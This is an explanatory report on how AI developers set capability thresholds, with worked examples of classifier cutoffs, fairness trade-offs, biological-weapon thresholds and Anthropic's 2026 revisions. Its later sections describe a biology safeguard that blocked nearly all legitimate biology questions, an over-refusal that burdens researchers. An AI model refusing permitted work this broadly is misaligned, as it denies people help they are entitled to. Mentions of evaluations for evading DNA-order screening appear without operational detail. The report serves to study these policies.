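# Capability thresholds in AI evaluations: how they are chosen, whom they affect and how they can be audited

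## What a capability threshold is and what would make it neutral

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model, set in advance, at which extra safeguards or restrictions are required. The ability is usually dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. AI companies began publishing such thresholds in 2023, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, issued its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set out the points at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable without adequate safeguards (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and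 colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework during 2025.

A threshold of this sort describes a model without referring to any biologist, bank or country. People encounter it only after a series of decisions, when a service refuses their request. Each of those decisions can make the refusals and the resulting burdens fall more heavily on some people than on others.

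### From a model test to a blocked request

A company first writes down its threshold, for example that a model could meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. It then tests a new model before release, for instance by comparing how well novices do with and without its help. Somebody at the company has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold, and the evidence may be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

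The declaration triggers a safeguard, often a classifier, which is a program that scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful. The company picks a score cutoff, and the system blocks any single request that scores above it. This is the first step that affects users directly. For example, if a doctoral student asks how to grow a virus for a vaccine experiment, she gets an answer or a refusal depending on which side of the cutoff her question falls. The cutoff and the capability threshold are on different scales, so a company can double the number of refusals by lowering the cutoff without changing the threshold.

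Capability thresholds are easy to confuse with risk thresholds and proxy thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on the acceptable probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give an example from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable that they advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A proxy threshold is a limit on something easier to measure than capability. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. Koessler and colleagues consider such a figure good enough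 for an initial filter but too crude a basis for deciding whether a model may be released.

A threshold can affect people unequally through its subject or its wording. If a company has a threshold for biology but none for history, biologists can face refusals that historians do not. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the main developers' cyber thresholds and found that OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm the company expects from it. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's, and customers of two companies with equally able models could face different restrictions.

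Testing introduces its own bias. When tests are inconclusive and a company errs on the side of caution, users in that field face restrictions because the tests are weak. Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between false alarms and missed dangers as a normative trade-off that can't be resolved with more data alone.

The safeguard then determines whom the restriction affects. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that company frameworks and compute rules place duties on developers of more capable models but hardly address which users may have access to them. A developer can therefore run, for example, a trusted access programme, which relaxes safeguards for users whose identity or purpose the developer has verified. A large laboratory with a legal department will probably find verification easier than a lone researcher.

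The form of release also affects when a model reaches a threshold. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm a model adds and multiply it by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface. The factor is below 1 for restricted access and can exceed 1 for open weights, which are model files that anyone may copy and alter. If the limit on expected harm is fixed, an open-weight model would reach it at a lower level of ability than a model behind a public interface. Anterola and colleagues describe their values as illustrative, but the structure of the calculation alone puts a greater burden on people who depend on open models.

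### Where the cutoff comes from

The last line in the chain has a simple theory. Suppose that a request is harmful with probability p, that a missed harm costs L and that a wrong block costs C. Letting the request through has an expected cost of pL. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the block is a mistake whenever the request is harmless. Blocking is the cheaper course when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, and collecting the terms in p gives the rule: block when

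**p > C/(C + L)**

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states the cutoff in this form and credits it to Elkan. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) derive a longer version in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that also includes the benefits of correct decisions. The two versions are the same when those benefits are zero.

If missing a harm and wrongly blocking a harmless request are equally bad, the cutoff is a 50% probability of harm. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a wrong block, the cutoff is 1%. The rule then refuses requests just above the cutoff, even though about 99 in 100 of them are harmless. A developer who fears a catastrophe will therefore knowingly refuse many innocent people, which is the right choice under this rule given how bad he considers each error.

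No cutoff is purely technical, however good the classifier, because no measurement supplies those two numbers. They depend on how bad we judge a small contribution to an epidemic or a lost week of vaccine research to be. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, calls decision cutoffs value-laden because whoever sets one has weighed, openly or not, false positives (harmless cases wrongly blocked) against false negatives (harmful cases missed). The weights can differ a good deal even in a field with decades of data. For the scores that US courts use to predict reoffending, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that give a missed reoffender from 2.6 to more than 15 times the weight of a false alarm. In the formula, a ratio of 2.6 gives a cutoff of 28% and a ratio of 15 gives about 6%.

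*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the rule also requires a calibrated classifier, meaning that, for example, about one in ten requests with a score of 10% is harmful. A score that only ranks requests from less to more suspicious is not enough. Calibration is hard to check for an AI safeguard because the company seldom learns whether the person behind a refused request meant any harm.

C and L can also differ between users. Suppose the cutoff is 1%, but a wrong block is ten times as bad for a biologist as for other users. Her cutoff should then rise to about 9%. If a missed harm in biology is also ten times as bad, her cutoff returns to 1%, because it depends only on the ratio of C to L. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for a single cutoff where a community both bears the burdens of the decisions and gets the benefits, as when a detained offender's likely victims live nearby. If the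 burdens are also roughly equal for everyone, the cutoff that is best for society is best for each community too. This argument doesn't fit an AI safeguard, because a wrong block burdens the biologist while the protection goes to the public at large.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a service receives 1,000,000 harmless requests, 2% of which concern biology. Its classifier applies the same cutoff to all of them and blocks 40% of the biology requests and 0.5% of the rest.

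| Harmless requests | Number | Share wrongly blocked | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 0.5% | 4,900 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 1.3% | 12,900 |

The company could truthfully publish an average false positive rate of about 1.3%, and most readers would think it low. Yet biology users send 2% of the harmless traffic and receive 8,000 of the 12,900 wrong blocks, or 62%. A harmless biology question is 80 times as likely to be blocked as any other harmless question. This barely shows in the average because biology is such a small part of the traffic. Even if the classifier blocked every biology request, the overall rate would rise only to about 2.5%.

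### Three meanings of neutral

Whether the safeguard in this example is neutral depends on whether "neutral" means the same rule, the same error rates or the same burden.

A capability threshold is neutral in the same-rule sense, because one cutoff applies to every request regardless of who sent it. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) calls the strict form of this idea single-threshold fairness: decisions are fair if and only if they come from a single cutoff on each case's true probability, whatever group the case belongs to. Its appeal is that two equally risky requests get equal treatment. But a rule can be neutral in form and still exclude a particular group. Corbett-Davies and Goel recall literacy tests, which did not mention race but kept African Americans from voting in parts of the United States until the 1960s.

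A subtler problem is that a company can't observe the true probability, so it applies its cutoff to a score, and the same score can correspond to different probabilities for different groups. US courts, for example, use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A judge who detained everyone with that score would be detaining women at a lower risk of reoffending than men.

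Under the same-error-rates meaning, a threshold is neutral if harmless users in each group are equally likely to be wrongly blocked and harmful requests in each group are equally likely to get through. The invented safeguard fails this test badly, with error rates of 40% and 0.5%. ProPublica, an American news organisation, applied the same test to COMPAS in 2016. It found that 44.9% of black defendants who were not rearrested had received a higher-risk label, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who were not rearrested. Most of the later argument about fairness in automated decisions goes back to that comparison.

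Burden is the harm that errors do to the people they affect. Suppose the company adjusts its cutoffs until every harmless request faces the same 1.29% chance of a wrong block. Biology users now receive 258 of the 12,900 wrong blocks, which matches their share of the traffic. Suppose also that a biologist loses two hours to each wrong block, because she has to find the method elsewhere, while anyone else loses one minute rephrasing the request. The biologists lose 516 hours and everybody else together loses about 211, so the users behind 2% of the traffic still bear about 71% of the burden. Equalizing burdens may therefore require different rules for different groups, which other industries accept. US oil and gas facilities, as Koessler and colleagues note, have to meet stricter risk limits for schools, hospitals and prisons. Under American disparate impact law, a rule that treats everyone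 alike can likewise be illegal because of its effects, but only if nobody can justify the disparity.

### Why the error rates cannot all match

Two results from 2016 and 2017 show that, in nearly all cases, even a good classifier cannot be neutral in every statistical sense at once.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set three conditions for a score. Applied to requests, calibration within groups means that one in ten requests scored at 10% is harmful, both among biology requests and among all others. Balance for the negative class means that harmless requests receive the same average score in both groups. Balance for the positive class means the same for harmful requests. They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only when it predicts perfectly or when both groups have the same base rate, which here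 is the share of requests that are harmful.

This follows from a little algebra. Let x be the average score of harmless requests and y the average score of harmful ones. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in every group. Calibration requires the average score in each group to equal that group's base rate b, so by + (1 − b)x = b, which rearranges to x = b(1 + x − y). If two groups have different values of b, the equation can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1. Every harmless request then scores 0 and every harmful one scores 1, so the classifier never errs.

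Chouldechova reached a similar conclusion for blocking decisions. Her formula relates the base rate b to a cutoff's precision (the share of blocked requests that are harmful), false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR).

**FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)**

Let b be the harmful share of a group's traffic. The system catches harmful requests that make up b(1 − FNR) of that traffic, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each one, it wrongly blocks (1 − precision)/precision harmless requests. Dividing the wrong blocks by the harmless share of the traffic, 1 − b, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same precision but different values of b, their false positive rates or false negative rates must also differ.

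As another hypothetical example, suppose that 1 in 100 biology requests is harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 other requests, and that the classifier has 50% precision and misses 10% of harmful requests in both groups. The false positive rate is then 0.9% for biology and 0.009% for the rest, a hundredfold gap that requires no flaw in the classifier beyond ordinary error. The base rates in the COMPAS data were much closer. Chouldechova gives rearrest rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

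Moving the common cutoff does not equalise the error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies every possible cutoff to a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At each one, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives. A separate cutoff for each group can equalise the error rates, but the groups are then no longer held to the same rule. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of calibration, equal error rates and equal block rates conflict, so requiring equal block rates does not solve the problem either.

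How much this matters in practice is open to dispute. Bell and Bynum (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found on five real datasets that many models have equal precision and equal rates of both types of error to within a small margin, even when base rates differ moderately. Their point is sound, but for rare harms the result depends on how one measures the margin. The two rates above, 0.9% and 0.009%, differ by less than one percentage point, so an auditor who tolerates a one-point difference would pass them as equal, even though the biologist is a hundred times as likely to be refused.

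Two other papers avoid the impossibility by changing the problem. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a counterexample for predictions of a quantity rather than a yes-or-no outcome, which could matter for a safeguard that estimated the amount of harm. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a rule can achieve both equal precision and equal error rates when people change their behavior in response to it. Users of AI services do change their behavior, by rephrasing requests or going elsewhere, but nobody knows whether they do so in the way the result requires.

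Long goes further and denies that unequal false positive rates are unfair at all. He imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a course, where every paper truly deserves an A or a B. The teacher's Bs are correct 80% of the time in both sections. One section has 20 true A papers and receives 10 Bs, of which 2 are wrong; the other has 10 true A papers and receives 20 Bs, of which 4 are wrong. The false positive rates are therefore 10% and 40%. Long argues that a student with a wrong B in the second section can complain about the mistake, but can't fairly say that the teacher treated his section worse, because the teacher used the same, equally reliable rubric for both sections and only the mix of papers differed.

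This argument is persuasive as far as it goes, and it means that the gap between 40% and 0.5% does not by itself show that the invented safeguard is unfair. But Long assumes that the grader is calibrated and that errors hurt everyone equally. Where errors hurt one group more, he accepts that different cutoffs may be right. He also accepts that people can object to a procedure that is less accurate than it could have been, and for AI safeguards that objection may be the serious one. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores loan applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores can be perfectly calibrated even though it turns away creditworthy people in low-scoring neighbourhoods. A classifier that reacted to the topic of a request and little else would have the same flaw. If one biology request in 100 is harmful, it would give every biology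 request a score of 1%, which is correct on average, and any cutoff below 1% would block the vaccine student as well as the poisoner.

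## How developers choose a threshold: the case of biological weapons

A developer writes its own threshold and compares its model with it before a classifier scores any biology questions. Biological weapons are a good case for studying this process because the large companies have settled on similar wording for their thresholds, and Anthropic has published several versions of its own, along with many of its test results.

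The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) compares the thresholds of six members of the Forum, an industry association: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies use roughly the same threshold, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. To apply it, a company has to choose a scenario, an actor, a baseline and a level of uplift (how much the model improves a person's performance). It then has to find tests and decide which results count as reaching the threshold.

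### How the wording moves the line

The wording of four of these companies, as it stood in May 2025, shows how much the choices can differ within one consensus.

| Company | Whom the model helps | Compared with | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | Other publicly available research or tools | "Material uplift", enough to produce and deploy a weapon reliably |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources of 2023 | "Significantly assist" |
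| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | None stated | "Significantly assist", with a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |

The scenario determines which stages of an attack count. Anthropic's threshold at the time covered significant help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, so significant help with one stage was enough. Amazon's threshold required that a non-expert could both produce and deploy one. A model that explained production very well but didn't help with any other stage could therefore reach Anthropic's threshold and stay below Amazon's.

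The choice of actor matters because a science graduate may be able to act on a laboratory protocol that a layperson would not understand. A model will therefore probably reach a threshold for helping graduates before it reaches one for helping laypeople. Microsoft had separate levels for different actors. A model that gave an expert some assistance with a known threat was at the "medium" level, while one that significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person was at "critical".

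The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold, even when everybody agrees on the facts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 in 1,000 attempts would succeed with the tools of 2021, 4 in 1,000 with today's free tools and 5 in 1,000 with a new model. The model multiplies the chance of success by 2.5 compared with the 2021 tools, but by only 1.25 compared with today's. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline can hide a growing danger. If each of five generations of models adds 25% to what the previous one made possible, the chance of success roughly triples, yet no single model shows an uplift above 1.25. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but after enough years every new model will exceed it, including one that adds nothing to what people can already download. The users of that model will then face restrictions that protect nobody.

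The Forum notes that companies set thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift without defining these words, so each developer has to judge how much uplift counts, and outsiders can't easily compare the results. It also points out that information alone doesn't give anyone a laboratory or dangerous materials. It therefore recommends that a company whose model reaches the consensus threshold respond with further risk assessment or safeguards, and consider the result together with its other thresholds.

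### Tests, pass marks and buffers

Companies turn the wording of a threshold into several kinds of tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model and judge what they receive. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who do not.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 is one of the more detailed public examples of how a developer chooses thresholds. A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. The two are the same model, which Anthropic offers to everyone as Fable 5, with extra safeguards, and to vetted partners as Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. For known biological weapons, Anthropic used three automated evaluations and set a mark for each in advance.

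- On two long tasks about planning how to acquire a virus, the mark was a score of 0.80. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91.
- On a set of virology questions with images, the mark was the average score of human experts, 0.221. Mythos 5 scored 0.56.
- On a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the lower of two marks required some success for all ten pathogens in the test. Mythos 5 managed two.

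These results are hard to combine, and the score of 0.77 shows how unreliable a pass mark can be. An earlier and generally weaker model, Mythos Preview, had scored 0.81 on the same task, so a strict reading of the mark would have treated only the weaker model as dangerous. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that the scoring scheme rewards, and does not consider the newer model less capable.

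Since models improve between tests, a developer may also want a safety buffer, a margin that triggers a warning before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. If a company repeats its tests after every fourfold increase, a model that passes with a sixfold margin should not reach the threshold before the next test. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large a buffer it needed, and that it would rely on informal estimates instead. Anthropic also disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer.

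Several companies use graded levels as a coarser buffer, triggering some action well before the level they consider intolerable. Any buffer shifts burdens from the public to users. The wider it is, the earlier biologists face restrictions on a model that is not yet dangerous enough, by the company's own definition, to need them.

### Deciding how much is too much

A company can derive its capability threshold from a risk threshold. In the method Koessler and colleagues describe, the company decides how much risk is acceptable, models the ways an AI system could lead to harm, finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and chooses safeguards that would bring the risk back within it. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate.

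A simplified version shows what such a derivation would need. Let N be the number of serious attempts at a biological attack each year, q the chance that one succeeds without the model, and u the factor by which the model multiplies that chance. The model then adds about Nq(u − 1) successful attacks a year. If R is the largest increase that society will accept, the threshold lies at

**u = 1 + R/(Nq)**

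In a hypothetical case, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and the developer sets a limit of one additional successful attack per thousand years. The threshold is then the point at which the model doubles each attempt's chance of success. With 100 attempts a year, the model would have to multiply that chance by 11 to reach the threshold, and with 10,000 it would have to raise it by only 10%.

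Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing the acceptable risk first makes motivated reasoning harder and helps a company spend its safety effort consistently. The formula supports their argument in one respect, because anyone who uses it has to state their assumptions. But nobody has a reliable value for N or q, so a company that wants a looser threshold can choose estimates that produce one. If it halved its estimate of N in the example, its threshold would move from a doubling to a tripling, and no outsider could prove the estimate wrong. Koessler and colleagues recognise this incentive to produce low estimates.

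Most companies rely on expert judgement instead. The Frontier Model Forum says current best practice is to decide from the accumulated evidence of many tests, since one test is unlikely to be conclusive. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced prespecified tests with this approach and required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests may miss new dangers or be more cautious than the threshold warrants. Experts can take account of surprises, such as the shorter answers of Mythos 5. But two careful panels may disagree about what is significant, and the final decision belongs to people whose company wants to release the model. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out a different threshold, for automated AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

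A benchmark pass mark removes most of the developer's discretion. Magic, a company that builds coding models, said in its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy that it would have to put a full system of dangerous-capability tests in place if its models scored above 50% on a public programming benchmark. xAI, the developer of Grok, stated in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 that a deployed system should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Magic's threshold is a rough proxy for general ability, and a programming score reveals little about a model's ability in biology. xAI's measures how well the safeguards refuse, so a very dangerous model could meet it by refusing reliably. An outsider with the test and access to the model can easily check either threshold, and the company can't reinterpret it after seeing the result. The drawback is that a fixed threshold still applies after the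 test has stopped being informative, whether because the questions have leaked into training data or because every new model passes.

Finally, a company can treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it can show otherwise. Anthropic does this with its threshold for known weapons. It found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 had crossed that threshold, and applied the safeguards because it had no compelling evidence that the model fell short. The same weighing of harms that justifies a low score cutoff supports this approach, which also gives the developer a reason to test well, because it could lift the restrictions only with better evidence. But for people with legitimate biology questions, the restrictions may never end, because proving that a model can't help a novice gets harder as models improve.

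### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct way to test whether a model helps novices is to have them do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Participants received safety training but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

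The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. They blocked the first group's access to language models and judged each result without knowing which group it came from.

The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with access to models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

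The other results lean towards some benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. A larger share of the group with models also succeeded at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that access to models multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the whole core sequence is a different one, although it also ends at 2.62.

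The main result does not show that the companies' biology thresholds are too cautious. Only nine people across the two groups completed the core sequence, and by a rough calculation, a trial of this size would probably fail to detect a doubling of a 6.6% success rate. Participants also had only 156 hours, in 39 four-hour sessions, whereas Anthropic, in its May 2025 wording, assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. If models mainly help people get past early obstacles, as the step-by-step results suggest, some of those who ran out of time might have finished if they had had longer.

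The trial's numbers also may not apply to the models of 2026. Participants found models useful for step-by-step instructions but struggled with a task that required the models to analyse genetic sequences, because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Later models may make fewer of these errors. Other obstacles, such as handling equipment, may remain even with a better model. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial doesn't separate model errors from other obstacles well enough to predict what a better model would change.

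Benchmark scores can't replace a trial with current models. Hong and colleagues noted at the outset that leading models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet the novices who used those models hardly did better in the end than novices who didn't. The high virology score of Mythos 5 is therefore weak evidence of what a novice could do with it. Repeating the trial with current models would provide much better evidence.

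Even if a perfect repeat of the trial showed an uplift of exactly 1.4, developers would still have to decide whether that is "significant". No company has stated whether it is, and developers can't use the formula above to decide without agreed values for N, q and R. A trial with novices also has no bearing on expert teams, which the second of Anthropic's two thresholds covers.

### How Anthropic rewrote its two thresholds

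Anthropic's system cards call these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with a basic technical background, while CB-2 concerns new weapons and well-resourced teams. The thresholds' current wording comes largely from two revisions in 2026.

The first came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. For the lower threshold, it kept the same actor, a person or group with something like an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the definition and required the weapons to have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It also dropped the comparison with the online resources of 2023 and the assumption of a year's work. The model now had to help people create or obtain a weapon and also deploy it, whereas help with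 obtaining, producing or deploying one had previously been enough. On a literal reading, these changes mostly make the threshold harder to reach. They have made little difference so far, because Anthropic applies the safeguards when in doubt.

The higher threshold changed more, and Anthropic changed it again in version 3.3 of its policy, issued on May 26. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, keeps that wording.

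| Policy | Actor | Help that counts | Harm in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantial uplift, for example through new designs or much faster development | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significant help to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
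| Version 3.3, May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Functional substitution for scarce human expertise, from design to deployment | Events comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. The scarce expertise belongs to a small group of specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide. A model reaches the threshold if such a team could use it to do the whole job when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of these specialists. "Otherwise" refers to a world with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023, so the higher threshold has a fixed baseline, while the lower one no longer states a baseline.

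The May revision widened the range of weapons the threshold covers but narrowed the kind of help that counts. An event on the scale of COVID-19 now qualifies, whereas previously only a far worse one did. A model that made an expert team twice as fast, or twice as likely to succeed, could plausibly have met the February threshold. It would not meet the May threshold as long as the team still needed its specialist.

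Anthropic said the revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern", and the change has some merit. Almost any good research tool helps experts, so a threshold set at significant help may fail to distinguish a dangerous model from a merely useful one. If the main barrier to new biological weapons is the need for one of a few hundred specialists, the threshold should mark the point at which a team can do without them. But if time and failed attempts stop more programmes than a lack of specialists does, the May wording focuses on the wrong capability. A team that already has a specialist gains nothing from a substitute, but it can still gain a lot from faster work and fewer failures.

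Version 3.0 also weakened the link between the thresholds and the actions they require. Anthropic originally set required safeguards for each capability level and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not have them ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI. Anthropic says that since February the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

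### Why Mythos 5 stayed below the higher threshold

Two weeks after the May revision, Anthropic published its conclusion that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. In the same document, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The two statements are compatible under the new definition. Anthropic concluded that the model can probably speed up an expert team's work on new biological weapons and materially raise its chances of success, and that it may already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. To reach CB-2, a model must be able to replace such an expert along the whole path from design to deployment. A model that can do so at most stages but fails at one is still below the threshold.

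Anthropic's strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in designing a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to complete it. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts, and three did not. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

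This result is striking, but the evidence is weak. All the teams had the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. There were also only six teams, and if the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the first two places by chance one time in five. The result does make it harder to claim that specialist knowledge still gives a large advantage once both groups have the model.

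Several red-teamers also reported that the model did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. The model performed about as well as the best of the 57 skilled people who had taken the same sequence design test.

Anthropic also considered the limitations of Mythos 5 and gave most weight to two. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, which is important for a threshold about new weapons. Its strategic judgement was also poor. It carried out plans even after identifying their flaws, and it underestimated how errors add up over a long project. In a separate trial, five teams of three people used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic added that it could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

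Anthropic also discounted the impressive results for a less convincing reason, which is that getting the best out of the model still takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several rounds of attempts. That is a good reason to doubt that a novice would benefit, but a much weaker one for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, which could hire people with both skills.

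The burden of proof also differs between the two thresholds. Doubt is enough to treat a model as having crossed CB-1, but Anthropic placed Mythos 5 "near the border" of CB-2 and still concluded that it had not crossed. Under the standard Anthropic adopted in October 2024, it would have needed to show that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with "near the border". The verdict would also have been harder to justify under the February wording, which described something close to significant uplift to well-resourced actors. Mythos 5 would have crossed that earlier threshold only if the uplift extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19, and the published results do not settle whether it does. Because Anthropic revised the threshold two weeks before it announced this borderline result, outsiders cannot tell how much the revision contributed to it, even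 if Anthropic's reasons were good.

The verdict had a limited effect on ordinary users, because Anthropic put new biology classifiers on Fable 5 anyway and began a trusted access programme for vetted researchers. The threshold may have mattered more for security. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect the files of models that reach CB-2 well enough to withstand even well-resourced attackers. It kept its existing security controls for Mythos 5 and acknowledged that a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting at the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. If Anthropic had concluded that the model had crossed CB-2, it would have been falling short of its own recommendation.

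Anthropic has since reached the same two verdicts on Claude Opus 5, which it treated in July 2026 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In September it reached them again for Mythos 5.1, this time "with some uncertainty".

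## Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards and the users they blocked

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, even though it had concluded that the model was still below its CB-2 threshold. In the first weeks, few sessions overall ran into a block, but people who asked about biology ran into one almost every time. Anthropic has since narrowed the block and opened a separate route for professional scientists.

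### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Earlier Claude models had classifiers for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it was no longer certain that these were enough, because well-resourced attackers might use the model for risky research and models had become better at real scientific tasks. Its example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which are used to deliver gene therapies. Models of Fable 5's class were better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same ability could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

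*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the safeguard works. Anthropic writes a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, defining the biology content that Fable 5 may handle. It uses these rules to prepare training data for the classifier, a smaller AI system trained to recognise restricted content in requests and answers. When the classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. That model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and is now Claude Opus 5.

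The hard part is dual-use content, which can serve good or harmful ends. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic wants the classifier to block both dual-use and clearly harmful content. As a safety margin, the classifier also blocks some content that is very likely benign. At launch, this margin was wide enough to include most of biology.

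Anthropic knew that the block would frustrate legitimate users, but argued that the alternative was to hold the model back from everybody for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. For the first weeks this is a good argument. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 had the same help as if Anthropic had released nothing, and programmers did not have to wait for a better biology classifier, which took about two months. But Anthropic could also, in principle, have opened the full model to vetted biologists on the day of release, and it was already planning a programme for a small number of them. The argument also gets weaker with time, because it justifies a broad block only for as long as Anthropic needs to build a narrower one.

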